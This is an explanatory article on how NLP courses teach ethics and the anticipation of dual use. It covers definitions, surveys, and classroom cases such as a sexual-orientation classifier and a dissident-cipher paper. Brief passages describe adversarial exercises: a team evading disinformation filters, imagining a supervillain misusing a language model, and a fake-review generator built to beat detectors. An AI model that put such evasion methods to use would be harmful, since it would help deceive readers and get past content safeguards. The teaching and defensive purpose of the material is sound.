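# Teaching ethics and the anticipation of dual use in natural language processing courses

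## What is dual use in language technology, and why teach it?

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computing that builds systems to analyse, translate or generate human language, such as machine translation, spam filters, speech transcription and chatbots. Its main scholarly society is the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), whose conferences publish much of its research. Universities teach NLP as a mixture of linguistics, statistics and programming. Since 2020, some of those teachers have proposed that every NLP student should also learn to foresee how someone could use a language technology to cause harm, and to design systems that do not hurt people by accident.

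In its loosest sense, "dual use" means that a technology made for a good or neutral purpose can also serve a harmful one. For example, a program that works out the meaning of new slang helps both lexicographers and censors. Writers disagree about a more precise definition. Some count accidents as dual use and others count only deliberate abuse, while in European export law the term depends on whether an army could use the item. The definition a teacher chooses determines which harms a class on dual use would cover, and which would be left to another class or not be taught at all.

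### How ethics entered the field

*The Social Impact of Natural Language Processing* (Hovy and Spruit, 2016) attributes the field's long neglect of ethics to the texts it studied. Researchers mostly worked on newspaper text and novels, which their writers had chosen to publish, often long before. Analysing a novel's grammar could not affect the novelist, so university ethics boards, which exist to protect the subjects of experiments, had no reason to review such work. Social media changed this, because the people who write tweets are alive, a system can guess their age or gender from their wording, and how someone uses that guess can affect them.

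Dirk Hovy, an NLP researcher, and Shannon Spruit, who works on the ethics of technology, also searched the ACL's online paper archive for words beginning with "ethic" and got three results: a panel discussion, a book review, and a paper that dealt mostly with legal and quality issues in data sets. The count probably makes the field look more careless than it was. Fort and Couillault (2016), in *Yes, We Care! Results of the Ethics and Natural Language Processing Surveys*, point out that ethical concerns appear in many NLP papers whose titles and keywords don't mention them.

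In 2015, Fort and Couillault ran two surveys, one for French-speaking researchers and one for the field worldwide, that asked, among other things, whether the curricula people took part in included any class on ethics. Of the 200 people who completed the international survey, 67.5% said no and 19% said yes. Excluding the rest, who declined to answer or left the question blank, nearly four in five said no. In the French survey, which 102 people completed, about 70% said no and 15% said yes.

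These figures come from people's reports about their own surroundings and are not a count of courses. Two colleagues in one department count twice, and a class that neither has heard of is not counted. People who finish a survey on ethics probably care about the subject more than their colleagues do, and the two researchers acknowledge that their questions were biased in the same direction. Both biases should have raised the share of yes answers, so the gap was, if anything, wider than it looks. The same respondents split almost evenly on whether they were responsible for the uses of what they built, with 52.5% saying they were and 44.5% saying they were not.

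Attention to ethics in NLP then grew fairly quickly. Bender (2020), in *Societal impacts of NLP*, lists a French study day on ethics in 2014, Hovy and Spruit's paper in 2016, ACL workshops on ethics in 2017 and 2018, and, by 2020, an ethics track at the ACL's main conference. Only a small group of people was involved. Hovy helped organise both workshops. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, helped with the first and had been working ethics into her university's master's programme in computational linguistics since 2016.

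A paper about prison sentences then showed how few rules the field had. In 2019 Huajie Chen and colleagues presented a model at EMNLP, a major NLP conference, that predicts the prison term for each charge against a defendant. It was trained on published records of the Supreme People's Court of China. The paper started an argument over whether the conference should have accepted it. *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death* (Leins, Lau and Baldwin, 2020) found that the call for papers' only remarks on research integrity dealt with anonymity, double submission, originality and truthfulness, so a reviewer who thought the project was wrong had no rule to cite.

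On 5 March 2020 the ACL adopted the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, and EMNLP reserved the right in its next call for papers to reject submissions on ethical grounds. The code is deliberately abstract. It includes principles such as avoiding harm and respecting privacy, but no method for anticipating harm. Leins and colleagues welcomed it as a beginning but doubted that the ACL could or should act as the field's ethical gatekeeper. They wrote that computer scientists should at the very least have the training "to perform a basic ethical self-assessment".

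### The proposal of July 2020

*Integrating Ethics into the NLP Curriculum* (Bender, Hovy and Schofield, 2020) is the plan of a tutorial for people who teach NLP or might, held at the ACL's annual meeting in July 2020. Bender, Hovy and Schofield suspect that people with no practice in handling ethical problems are easily overwhelmed by them and then do nothing. They therefore argue that the practice should start early and that ethics should enter the curriculum of all NLP students "not as an elective, but as a core part of their education". The tutorial ran for a little over three hours, most of it spent trying out classroom exercises and discussing how to teach them.

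They chose dual use, bias and privacy as the topics that most often underlie ethical problems in NLP research. Under bias, students learn how data over- or under-represents groups of speakers and how human prejudice gets into text. Privacy concerns the people whose words end up in a data set. Dual use, as they describe it, has two parts. Students learn to anticipate malicious reuse, in which someone repurposes a technology for harmful ends that its makers did not intend. Students also learn to design systems that do not cause inadvertent harm, which is unintended damage from ordinary use.

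Bender and colleagues argue for teaching dual use, even though there are codes and reviewers, because other disciplines have well-tried ways of approaching such problems and NLP had no agreed way. Their suggested reading on dual use came from an immunology journal. They also claim that inexperience leads to inaction. They offer no data for this, though it is plausible enough and the 2015 survey is at least consistent with it. Hovy, one of the three tutors, had written with Spruit in 2016 that dual-use problems seem hardly solvable by the individual researcher and need a concerted effort by the whole community. This is a difficulty for the case for teaching, since a course trains individuals. The two positions are compatible if courses are how a community comes to share a habit. Bender and colleagues seem to have had this in mind when they planned an online pool of lesson plans, assignments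 and readings to which everyone could contribute.

### Competing definitions

The term "dual use" is older than the field's interest in it. The earliest use that *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation* records is in a 1993 article on weapons of mass destruction, where it referred to products that go into such weapons and also have legitimate applications. In arms control, the term came to distinguish civilian from military use. In biology, according to *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, concern moved during the 2000s from equipment to research, and the "dual-use dilemma" came to mean the predicament of a scientist whose findings a malevolent outsider could exploit. *Dual-Use and Trustworthy?* describes a similar shift in writing on artificial intelligence, from contrasting civilian and military use towards contrasting beneficial and harmful use.

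European Union law keeps the older sense of dual use. According to the EUR-Lex summary *dual use export controls*, Regulation 2021/821 defines dual-use items as those, including software, that can serve both civil and military purposes. Exporters need authorisation for anything on a list of ten categories, from nuclear materials to aerospace. Language technology is not one of them, and the nearest are "computers" and "telecommunications and information security". But a researcher can count as an exporter, as can anyone who transmits a listed item electronically. Cybersurveillance items also need authorisation if they are likely to be used for internal repression or serious violations of human rights, so a tool that sorts citizens' messages for a secret police could fall under the rules even without military involvement.

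Hovy and Spruit (2016) gave NLP a much broader notion of dual use. Their section on the topic starts from an idea they credit to the philosopher Hans Jonas, that researchers who mean no harm can still cause unintended consequences that damage people's lives. In *Thorny Roses*, Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) read the 2016 definition as "unintended consequences of research" and object that it leaves out malicious reuse.

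The examples in the 2016 paper count against that objection, because most of them involve deliberate misuse. Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, can settle who wrote a historical text, but it can also expose an anonymous political dissenter. Methods for decoding slang and hidden messages can serve censorship, and techniques that detect fake reviews can also generate them. Only one example, search and educational software that marks down non-standard language, describes harm in ordinary use. Hovy and Spruit also urge more attention to how other people appropriate NLP for their own ends.

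The misreading arises from the word "unintended", which doesn't specify whose intention is meant. A censor who misuses a researcher's work intends the harm, even though the researcher does not. Hovy and Spruit describe dual use from the researcher's side, so their notion covers malicious reuse as well as accidents. Van Miltenburg (2025), in *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation*, reads it the same way and calls the 2023 definition the narrower of the two. The criticism is still partly right, because the 2016 wording groups the persecution of dissidents with the accidental harm done by a clumsy spelling tutor and has no separate term for deliberate harm.

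*The Enemy in Your Own Camp* (Hovy, 2016), a separate paper at the same conference, worked through the fake-review example. Hovy wanted to know how well detection would hold up once forgers used NLP too, and the only way to find out was to build the forger's program. He used about 121,000 reviews from the site Trustpilot, with the age and gender of each reviewer. One generator chose each word on the basis of the six before it. A better one first invented a reviewer's gender, age and type of product, then wrote in the manner of such a person. When half of the reviews were fake and the detection program could see the reviewer's details, it scored 88.4 out of 100 on F1, a standard measure of accuracy, against the simple generator, and 77.4 against the better one. Human judges did worse than the program. They saw 100 real and 100 generated reviews, and 87% of their answers were "real". A study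 undertaken to protect readers of reviews therefore also worked out how to fool them, and the point is stronger now that language models are far more capable than these generators.

By Kaffee and colleagues' definition, dual use occurs when someone maliciously reuses an artefact whose makers meant no harm. An artefact is anything a project produces that others can reuse, such as code, data or a trained model. They deliberately kept the definition narrow so that newcomers could apply it, after respondents to their survey of the field found a draft too vague. They also cite the bioethicist David Resnik's warning that a definition can fail by being too broad as easily as by being too narrow. Their definition explicitly excludes harmful side effects, such as the gender disparities that translation systems produce, and tasks whose main use is already harmful, such as predicting whether offenders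 will offend again.

The limits in Kaffee and colleagues' definition make it easier to apply than Hovy and Spruit's, but they are less clear than they look. Kaffee and colleagues open their paper with an online mental health company that used ChatGPT to answer people who had come for help, and call this misuse. The case raises serious questions about consent, but the company does not seem to have meant anyone harm, so it would not count under their own definition. They also say that their notion of harm centres on violence rather than sanction, which is roughly violence that those in power regard as justified. Read literally, that would exempt a government that censors its critics and thinks itself right to do so. They can hardly mean this, since the checklist they derive from the definition asks about surveillance by governmental institutions. A teacher who adopts the definition will have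 to amend that part. In discussing education, they quote the 2020 proposal in full as a proposal for teaching dual use, although its second half, on designing against inadvertent harm, falls outside their own definition.

Researchers who work on the security of language models have found it useful to distinguish dual use from misuse. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) defines dual use as the fitness of the same model for legitimate and illegitimate purposes, and misuse as an act that violates the model's purpose. The paper coded 80 papers on NLP security for each term separately and found that misuse came up in 37% of them and dual use in none. By these definitions, what the 2023 definition calls dual use is misuse. The distinction helps in a classroom because a model's capacity for harm exists, and students can discuss it, before anybody has abused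 it.

### Four systems under each definition

The table sorts four example systems to make the differences clearer: a program that detects depression from people's writing, a detector of fake reviews, a translation system that gets people's gender wrong, and a tool for courts that predicts reoffending.

| System | EU export rules | Hovy and Spruit | Bender and colleagues | Kaffee and colleagues |
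|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression detector | Only if armed forces could use it, or a state is likely to use it for repression | Yes | Yes, under both halves | Only where someone turns it against people on purpose |
| Fake-review detector | No obvious military use | Yes, one of their own examples | Yes, as repurposing | Yes |
| Gender errors in translation | The error makes no difference | Yes, by the wording | By the wording yes, but bias is a separate topic | No, excluded by name |
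| Reoffending predictor | No obvious military use | Yes, if the harm is unintended | As inadvertent harm; also a matter of bias | No, excluded by name |

Bender and colleagues ask teachers whether someone who had built an accurate depression detector should release it as an app. In autumn 2014 Samaritans, a British charity that runs a helpline for people in distress, launched a similar app named Radar. According to the BBC's *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app*, Radar searched tweets for phrases such as "hate myself" and "tired of being alone", and emailed subscribers when somebody they followed used one. Samaritans suspended it within weeks. Nobody had told the people it monitored or asked for their consent, and critics feared that these people would start to censor themselves in a place where they had been finding support. Critics also saw that a bully could subscribe as easily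 as a friend, and would then get an email whenever the victim was at a low point.

One simple design can allow both kinds of harm. These harms were feared, not recorded, but the fears were specific, and a designer could have had them before the launch. Hovy and Spruit's notion of dual use covers all of them. The 2020 wording does too, but it classes the bully's use as repurposing and the monitoring of people without their knowledge as a matter of design. Kaffee and colleagues' definition covers only the bully. It is also unclear whether that definition covers an insurer that uses depression scores to set premiums, because the insurer wants to price a risk and may not count as malicious. The EU's test is flawed in a different way, since it would cover an army that used such a program to look after its own recruits, with no evident harm, but would miss the bully, whose use is civilian.

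The three definitions based on harm agree on the fake-review detector. The remaining difficulty is that people who build defences tend to think dual-use concerns don't apply to their work. Lent and colleagues found that some researchers described their defensive methods as unlikely or impossible to misuse. In one paper from their sample, Yang and colleagues took the opposite view, that attackers could study the defence to get around it. Likewise, a forger who gets hold of the fake-review detector can run every fake through it and post only those that pass.

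A translation system that turns a gender-neutral sentence about a doctor into one about a man is being used as its makers intended, but it makes systematic errors. Kaffee and colleagues don't count this as dual use because the harm comes from the social context, through biased data and models. Hovy and Spruit's wording covers it, but they discuss errors that affect particular groups under other headings, such as exclusion, before they turn to dual use, so they may not have meant to include it. The tutorial would presumably cover it in the session on bias. All of them consider the error important, but they classify it differently.

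It is harder to justify excluding the reoffending predictor. Kaffee and colleagues cite Leins and colleagues for the view that its primary use is harmful, but Leins and colleagues examined a different task, the model that predicts prison terms in China. They said the problem with that model was its primary use, and not chiefly dual use or misuse, but wrote only that it is "arguable" that decisions about human freedom need more than an algorithm can give. Others dispute even that. *On the Ethical Limits of Natural Language Processing on Legal Text* (2021), a reply in the same debate, defends appealing to general principles as a check on ad hoc moral intuitions, which other people probably do not share. A definition that excludes tasks "where the primary uses are malicious or harmful" therefore needs prior agreement about which tasks those are, and there is none on legal prediction.

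The content of a class on dual use depends on the definition the teacher adopts. A teacher who followed the EU would cover export law, including the control list, who counts as an exporter, and what to ask a foreign police force that wants a message classifier. This would be worth an hour, but it wouldn't apply to most student projects. Under Hovy and Spruit's notion, dual use could take up the whole course, since biased output is also an unintended consequence. Bender and colleagues avoid this by giving bias and privacy their own sessions. The 2023 definition gives students a narrower task, which is to take an artefact, imagine an adversary, and ask what that person could do with it. The fake-review detector is an ideal assignment for this, Radar fits partly, and translation belongs in the session on bias.

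The reoffending predictor is not dual use by the 2023 definition, and a session on bias would tend to ask whether it treats groups equally, not whether a court should have one. A course that combined the three topics of 2020 with the 2023 definition would need another session to cover whether to build a system at all. The 2020 wording therefore seems better for the classroom, provided that the teacher distinguishes its two parts. A researcher filling in a form before publication benefits from a precisely defined term, but a student who thinks of the insurer has done what the exercise asks and should not lose marks because the insurer has no malicious intent.

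### The objection that any tool can be misused

Some people in the field see little point in discussing dual use. In October 2024 Emiel van Miltenburg, then chair of the ACL's special interest group on language generation, surveyed its members about dual use because the ACL's executive board had asked every special interest group to report on the problem. Of the 400 to 500 people on the mailing list, 23 replied, and two of them rejected the premise. One wrote that language generation could be used maliciously like any other technology, and saw no problem specific to it. The other called the question ridiculous, and said that the dangers of matches, a hammer or a kitchen sink depend on how creative you want to get.

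van Miltenburg concedes that people can abuse anything. The reply in the report is about obligation: academics receive a salary to acquire knowledge and share it, and people in so privileged a position should ask what kind of society they want and how their work affects it. That answers "why us?" well enough. It does little for the respondent with the hammer, who could agree with every word and still ask why language technology deserves a class when carpentry gets none.

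In *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, the philosopher Thomas Douglas (2014) argues that a dual-use problem arises only when the risk of bad use is high enough to make it unclear whether the person may go ahead. It is not enough that knowledge could serve both good and bad ends. Matches don't raise a dual-use problem, because their dangers are familiar and hardly anyone doubts that a shop may sell them. But it is unclear whether the maker may go ahead with a program that writes reviews in the voice of an invented customer, or an app that reports a stranger's low moods. The exercises address this kind of doubt.

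The objection does apply to the loosest sense of the term. If dual use means only that something could cause harm, every artefact has it and the label distinguishes nothing. Kaffee and colleagues want researchers to ask, among other questions, whether anyone could use their artefacts for military purposes, to oppress people, or to manipulate them. Lent and colleagues observe that for work on the security of language models, the answer to these three questions will typically be yes. Questions that usually get the same answer give researchers little help in deciding which projects to worry about. Students need practice in judging degree: who would want to do this, how hard it would be without the new tool, how bad the result would be, and what the maker could change. Hovy's experiment quantifies part of this by measuring how much harder detection becomes when the forger has a better model.

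Estimates of this kind can be wrong, and the best-known one in NLP may have been. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write news articles and stories, but released only a small version for fear that people would adapt the full one to produce propaganda. Some researchers thought the company wanted publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in stages over the next nine months while it and other organisations studied the effects. It found minimal evidence of misuse and published the largest version in November. Leins and colleagues call the effort commendable, but note that it was voluntary and that few institutions could afford to do the same. The outcome does not settle whether the fear was reasonable. The lack of visible misuse could mean that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, but it could equally mean that abusers had not yet used the model or that nobody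 had noticed them.

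## How are students taught to foresee misuse?

Students work through cases to learn to judge how likely and how harmful a misuse would be. The July 2020 tutorial was largely a trial of such cases, and some sixty contributors, including the three tutors, wrote up the discussions in the ACL Wiki's *Notes on Teaching Ethics in NLP*. The notes are a rough mix of cases, class formats, marking methods and concerns about all three, and few of the assignments are finished. But a teacher can put together a full class session from them. Most of the dual-use exercises follow a similar plan.

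### The parts of a session

The plan starts with a learning outcome, a statement of what students will be able to do after the class. According to the tutorial's slides, *Integrating Ethics in the NLP curriculum* (Bender, Hovy and Schofield, 2020), a good outcome is attainable in the time available, describes what students will do, names a concrete skill, and can be observed in something students say or make. "Understanding dual use" would not qualify because it names no skill that a teacher could observe. For dual use, the slides' outcomes are that students can recognise the dual nature of an issue and analyse the pros and cons. For longer projects, students should be able to come up with arguments and explanations for both sides.

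A student could meet these learning outcomes without making a decision, for example by listing five advantages and five dangers of a program. The exercises require more, since they end in questions such as what to tell a colleague or whether to release an app. A teacher who wants students to practise making such decisions should probably include them in the outcomes, so that students know they count.

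Students do background reading before class. ACL Wiki describes them as having little or no experience discussing research ethics, and says a rich conversation is unlikely without some shared vocabulary. It suggests the Nuremberg Code and the Belmont Report, two classic statements on research with human subjects, along with recent NLP papers. If the case concerns a particular group, it also suggests readings that represent the voices of the group's members.

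The contributors preferred real cases to toy problems, but they saw a risk in using them for a short discussion. People who work in computing can easily reduce a social problem to labels and an accuracy score and lose sight of the people involved. Assigning roles to students helps prevent this, because a student who has to speak for an insurance company, or for someone it turned down because of a wrong prediction, has to work out what that party wants.

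After the discussion, each student writes a short position statement. The teacher announces the marking criteria beforehand, because students used to problems with one correct answer can't otherwise tell what a good contribution looks like.

A small version fits into an hour. In one format for a class of about 30, groups of three each spend ten minutes discussing a different technology and making notes, then present for one minute. Every student then writes 300 words arguing for or against building the technology, which count for most of the marks. The teacher checks whether the text addresses the dangers raised in class and whether its conclusion follows from the arguments, and gives extra credit for ways to reduce the harm.

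### The student with the classifier

In the tutorial's main classroom case, a student wants to explore gendered language in the LGBTQ community. The student is very engaged in the community, has access to data, and plans to write a text classifier to distinguish LGBTQ from heterosexual language. The class has to decide what to tell the student.

Students can work through the case with methods from value sensitive design, an approach to technology that begins with the people it affects and what matters to them. The class first lists the stakeholders. University of Washington's *Methods*, a teaching guide on technology policy, distinguishes direct stakeholders, who use a tool, from indirect stakeholders, who are affected by it without using it. If a hospital's record system is closed to patients, doctors and insurers are direct stakeholders and patients are indirect ones, even though an error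 in a record could lead to the wrong treatment.

*Societal Impact of NLP*, a set of lecture slides also from the University of Washington, uses a finer typology for language technology that D'Arcy and Bender published in 2023. The typology separates people who choose to use a system from people who have no choice, such as a caller who must get past a virtual agent to reach the emergency services. It also separates harm to individuals from harm to communities, and includes the people whose words or labour go into building the system. The table applies these distinctions to the classifier.

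| Position | Who this could be | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Uses it by choice | The student and other linguists | They mistake the habits of one online group for the language of a whole community |
| Uses it without a choice | Newcomers to a forum that screens accounts with it | The forum turns away people whose writing doesn't fit the pattern |
| Individual whom others classify | Anyone who posts online | A stranger learns what the person had told only a few friends, or believes something false |
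| Community | LGBTQ people as a group | A stereotype of how they talk spreads, and censors gain a filter |
| Source of the data | People whose posts the student collected | Their words train a system to which they never agreed |

Stakeholder lists get long, so the University of Washington guide has students select a few stakeholders and explain their choices. In this case, the people being classified have the strongest claim to be selected. The lecture slides describe two harms to them. A correct label can move information from a setting where the person chose to share it to one where they did not, and others may believe a false label over what the person says about themselves. A more accurate classifier would reduce the second harm but increase the first.

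In *Computational Ethics*, an undergraduate lecture, Tsvetkov (2022) offers a useful way to separate the harm a system does when it works from the harm its errors cause. Students consider an imaginary program that predicts people's IQ from their photos and texts. They first assume that it is 100% accurate and ask who could be harmed, then turn to its errors. A program that predicted sexual orientation could be dangerous even if it were accurate, because, as Tsvetkov reminds students, many countries prosecute gay people and some impose the death penalty.

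She then discusses a real study from 2017, known as the "AI Gaydar", that predicted sexual orientation from photographs on a dating website. It reported an accuracy of 81% for men and 74% for women, but its sample contained equal numbers of gay and straight people, unlike any general population. If a text classifier were right about 81% of gay men and 81% of straight men, and 50 of every 1,000 men on a platform were gay, it would flag about 41 of the 50 gay men and about 181 of the 950 straight men. Fewer than one in five of the men it flagged would be gay. A police force that trusted the program would therefore mostly target straight men, but it would also identify about 41 gay men who had reason to hide.

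### Writing the value scenario

Next, students write a value scenario, a technique that Nathan, Klasnja and Friedman proposed in 2007. An ordinary design scenario is a story about someone using a product, usually with a happy ending. A value scenario describes a technology in wide use over a long time, follows users and other stakeholders, and imagines what could go wrong. The University of Washington slides list five elements: stakeholders, pervasiveness, time, systemic effects and value implications. Students there often have about 200 words for it. For the classifier, a group might write something like this:

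> A student publishes the classifier so that linguists can study how gay and trans people talk online. A dating site uses it to suggest matches, and an advertising firm adds it to a package it sells to shops, schools and recruiters. After five years most large platforms run something similar. Daniel, who is 16, has told only two friends, in a gaming chat, that he is gay. His school's safety software scores the chat and sends his parents a notice. Marta is straight but picked up her slang from drag shows. Her parents get a notice too, and they don't believe her when she says it is wrong. The story spreads, and teenagers begin to write in flat, careful sentences. The forum where the student collected the data goes quiet, and some recruiters start to wonder why certain applicants write so carefully.

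The stakeholders include Daniel, Marta, both sets of parents and the members of the forum, none of whom chose the program. Pervasiveness and time matter because one school with one licence would have caused two family quarrels, while five years of general use change how a generation writes. That change is the systemic effect, and no individual customer caused it. The value implications are the loss of privacy, of the freedom to decide whom to tell, of trust between Marta and her parents, and of a place to talk. Nobody in the scenario acts out of malice, since the school wanted to protect children and the advertising firm wanted to sell something. A class that looked only for malicious people would probably have missed most of the harm.

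### Who gains, and what to tell the student

The participants in the tutorial wondered what a "gaydar" classifier was for, and whether its benefit was supposed to be progress in linguistics. They found it easier to see harmful uses than good ones. A class can go further by separating the student's question from the student's tool. The question was about gendered language, which might mean how people in the community use pronouns or address one another, and studying that doesn't require a program that labels strangers. The categories also overlap, because a transgender woman who is attracted to men may well be heterosexual, and her writing would belong in both.

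A group could make better arguments for building something. *Practising responsibility* (Nissim, Patti and Savoldi, 2026) describes an ethics course in which students discuss how filtering slurs out of data sets can further marginalise the communities that have reclaimed those words. A program that could tell a friendly use of a slur from an attack might keep legitimate posts online. A group could also aim to expose a threat to the privacy and safety of gay men and women, as the 2017 study did. But a warning is only useful if somebody can act on it. When Hovy built a generator of fake reviews, people who detect fakes could improve their methods in response. People can do little to change their faces, and those who disguise their slang suffer the harm that the scenario describes.

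The remaining options are to build the classifier, change the project or drop it. The case for building the classifier as proposed is the weakest. Dropping the project would abandon a legitimate question, and might also mean that a teacher from outside the community tells a member not to study it. The student's involvement makes a careless misreading of the data less likely, but it doesn't amount to consent from everyone else on the forum.

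Changing the project therefore seems best. The student could ask the forum's members for permission, study which words people use and how, report results only for groups, and release no model. A student who cares more about wrongly deleted posts could classify how a message uses a word, without classifying the writer. But whether a slur is friendly often depends on who says it, so the program might still end up inferring the writer's identity. A student who notices this problem deserves good marks whichever option they defend.

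### The paper about dissenters

In another case that Bender and colleagues wrote for project work, a paper submitted to an ACL conference claims to break the ciphers that dissenters use on social media. Students have to say who benefits, and whether releasing the method in a peer-reviewed venue is better than not knowing about it.

This case differs from the classifier because the method already exists. If the paper were rejected, its writers could still post it online or sell it. The argument for publication is that a government with a large censorship office may have worked out the same method. In that case, publication would warn dissenters that their code is no longer safe without giving the censors anything new. The tutorial's slides also cite Hans Jonas for the idea that people will use any technology that is available, which, if true, makes warning the targets more urgent.

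The argument against publication is that it would give the method, with the reviewers' improvements, to a government that didn't have it. Censors can pay someone to read conference papers, while most dissenters are too busy to read them.

Much depends on whether the dissenters or the censors can respond faster. If the dissenters are a small group with an agreed cipher, they can switch to a new one in a day, so the warning is valuable and the published method soon goes out of date. But if the "cipher" is slang that thousands of strangers have developed over years, nobody can announce a replacement without also announcing it to the censors, so publication mostly helps the censors. The question offers only two options, but the researchers could also warn organisations that support dissidents first, or publish the finding that such ciphers are breakable and keep their code to themselves.

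Students should also examine the word "claims", because a deciphering program that is often wrong is dangerous to people who have never opposed anyone. The University of Washington slides mention a 2017 case in which police arrested a man after a translation system got his words wrong. A teacher who uses the exercise today should also ask how much the paper adds to what a general-purpose language model can already do with coded slang, a question that was less pressing in 2020. If it adds little, the paper is less harmful and the warning is less valuable.

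Peer review is the natural format for teaching students to foresee misuse. ACL Wiki's contributors suggested a double-blind version, in which reviewers and writers don't know each other's names. They also thought that mixed groups of undergraduates and graduate students might work better, since undergraduates may never have seen a review. Students in the University of Washington's 2025 course *Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* have an ethics paper-reviewing assignment as well as coding work.

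### Debate and role play

In a debate, the teacher assigns the sides, which frees students from feeling that only one view is socially acceptable. In the ACL Wiki example, for a class of 10 to 25, some groups argue for the benefits of a mental health app and others for its disadvantages. In a variation, students later argue against their own earlier position, which is the most direct test in the notes of whether they can argue both sides.

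Students in Groningen turned the format into a card game called Debatable. Players argue for a position whether or not they believe it, and the group votes on who was most convincing. Nissim and colleagues think the game's emphasis on rhetoric over factual correctness suits a subject with few definite truths. This emphasis seems to be a weakness for foreseeing misuse, because how easily someone could abuse a tool and how much damage they could do are partly questions of fact. A good speaker can win the vote while being wrong about both.

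In role play, students defend a person's interests as well as taking a side. In one case from the notes, about a dialogue system for truck drivers, students play the regulator who must approve it, the company executive who wants profits, the developer, and the driver. Drivers complain of overwork, and the company might use the system to keep exhausted drivers alert instead of reducing their workload. A debate about benefits and drawbacks could miss this problem if nobody speaks for the driver, because safer driving sounds like a benefit.

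Role-play exercises require preparation. At George Mason University in Virginia, Hingle, Rangwala and colleagues used role-play cases to improve computing students' understanding of the ethics of algorithms. Hingle and Johri later set out guidelines for other teachers in *Role-Play Case Studies to Teach Computing Ethics* (2024). In one version, students watch videos and read about a case, perhaps the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, then answer questions and draw a map of the concepts involved. They then act out a partly scripted scene with a moderator and draw another map as a group. The teacher can compare the maps from before and after the scene, but the exercise takes much more than an hour.

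### Attackers and villains

Another exercise in the notes splits the class into a team that flags disinformation and a team that tries to get past the flags. In a similar introductory programming assignment, students write a filter for a social network for cats that removes every post with the word "dog", and then the dogs learn to get around it.

When the attacking team succeeds, everyone can see that misuse is possible without taking the teacher's word for it. This makes the format a good response to the researchers in Lent and colleagues' sample who saw little or no risk in their own defences. However, it trains a narrow skill, and a team that concentrates on evasion may never ask whether a government could use a perfect disinformation filter to silence its critics. The notes therefore add a discussion of censorship, of sarcasm that the filter misclassifies as misinformation, and of homeopathy,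 which some cultures regard as medicine and others as nonsense.

A quicker exercise asks students to imagine that they are a supervillain using a large language model such as GPT-3 to cause havoc. They might suggest fake news or large numbers of automated accounts. The exercise needs almost no preparation and makes it easier for shy students to propose harmful uses. But many people who misuse language technology have more ordinary aims, so a teacher could repeat the exercise with an insurance manager as the villain.

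Karën Fort, one of the two researchers behind the 2015 surveys, has taught a simpler seminar since 2018, according to slides hosted by ERCIM, a European network of research institutes. Students work in groups of three or four and are not graded. Each group gets one newspaper article in its own language. The group has 40 minutes to read, discuss and prepare, then five minutes to explain the issue to the class without slides and another five to take questions.

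### Speculative fiction

*Black Mirror* is a television series whose episodes take a current technology a step further and show what goes wrong. Casey Fiesler, who teaches at the University of Colorado Boulder, turned it into a class exercise, the "Black Mirror Writers Room", described in *Run Wild a Little With Your Imagination* (Klassen and Fiesler, 2022). Small groups choose a technology or an issue, such as misinformation or social media privacy. They discuss where it might be in the future, what harm could result and whose story would best convey the warning. They then write the blurb for an episode on a slide that looks like Netflix. Finally, they consider a "Light Mirror", or how people could prevent this future.

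Klassen interviewed 12 university teachers who had used this exercise or one like it. One group of their students imagined an AI interviewer that shuts an autistic job applicant out of all work because the applicant doesn't make eye contact. Another group imagined a medical app that replaces human diagnosis and then fails to recognise a pandemic. The teachers found the exercise fun, creative and engaging, and some valued being able to raise ethics without lecturing. One who taught machine learning was comfortable explaining algorithms but very reluctant to lecture on ethics.

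The praise should be discounted somewhat because Klassen and Fiesler's sample probably leaves out teachers who tried the exercise once and gave up. They recruited people who had publicly said they used it or who answered a call on social media. The students' reactions are also second-hand, reported from memory by their teachers.

Morgan Ames, who used the exercise at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks speculation is useful but warned that people rely heavily on their own experience when they speculate. In her earlier work as a designer, colleagues who had to imagine a user almost always came up with a middle-class white person. The interviews suggest that this happens in class too. Gender came up in several of the students' stories, but none of the specific examples the teachers described involved race, and most of the teachers had few students of colour.

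Students who imagine only people like themselves will foresee only some of the harm. Writing a value scenario helps with this more than writing a television episode, which needs a good plot and one memorable victim. Students writing a value scenario have to start from a list of stakeholders, so a teacher can see who is missing.

### Letting a language model list the harms

Language models could change the first step of all these exercises, because a student can ask one for possible misuses and get dozens within seconds. No published classroom study from 2025 or 2026 seems to test what students learn this way. The nearest match is a 2024 conference paper on students' views of using a language model for a professional ethics assignment, cited in *Beyond the Benefits* (2025), a systematic review of the harms of generative AI in computing education.

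A model's list might introduce students to people they had never thought about, which would help with the narrowness that Ames described. It might also discourage them from searching, since a long list looks complete. Until somebody studies this, it seems sensible for students to write their own list first and compare it with the model's afterwards. The teacher can then mark what they say about the differences.

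In a related exercise, *Design a Computational Ethics Homework Assignment*, students write a homework assignment for their own course but don't have to complete it. They need a framework for identifying who benefits from an NLP system and who could be harmed by it, rather than a list of dangers, which would be easier to copy.

### Marking opinions

The teachers in the notes worried about marking someone's opinion. They could mark participation instead, for example by requiring a set number of forum posts or a list of pros and cons of a fixed length, so that their own views don't affect the mark. In the Groningen course, Nissim and colleagues mark the weekly assignments only 0 or 1 and base the final assessment on a group project with a report and on individual reflections. They considered a multiple-choice exam and an essay, but thought neither would give students the best chance to consolidate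 what they had learned.

Courses can also assign short pieces of writing. For the University of Washington's *Conversational Agents / ASR / LLMs Ethics or Bias Journal Entry* (2025), students write a page or two of opinion for 15 points. For the university's *Term Paper Feedback*, students comment on each other's drafts under set headings, such as what they learned from the paper and what they still wonder about. With these headings, students give useful comments without judging anyone's opinions.

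Grading by counting contributions is safe, but students can fill a list without thinking, or now have a language model fill it for them. The criteria for the 300-word text seem better because they concern reasoning. Two teachers who disagree about the classifier can still agree that an essay ignored the people the classifier mislabeled, or that its conclusion contradicts an earlier paragraph. Grading the reasoning takes longer than counting, but it is less subjective than teachers fear.

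### Students without the words, and teachers too

Teachers usually help students who lack the vocabulary of ethics by giving the whole class a short introductory lesson along with the advance reading. Some contributors to ACL Wiki noted that not every education system encourages students to question a published scientific paper, so students may be more puzzled by being asked to criticise one than by any technical term. Fort's newspaper articles avoid some of these difficulties because they need no special vocabulary and nobody expects a student to defer to a newspaper.

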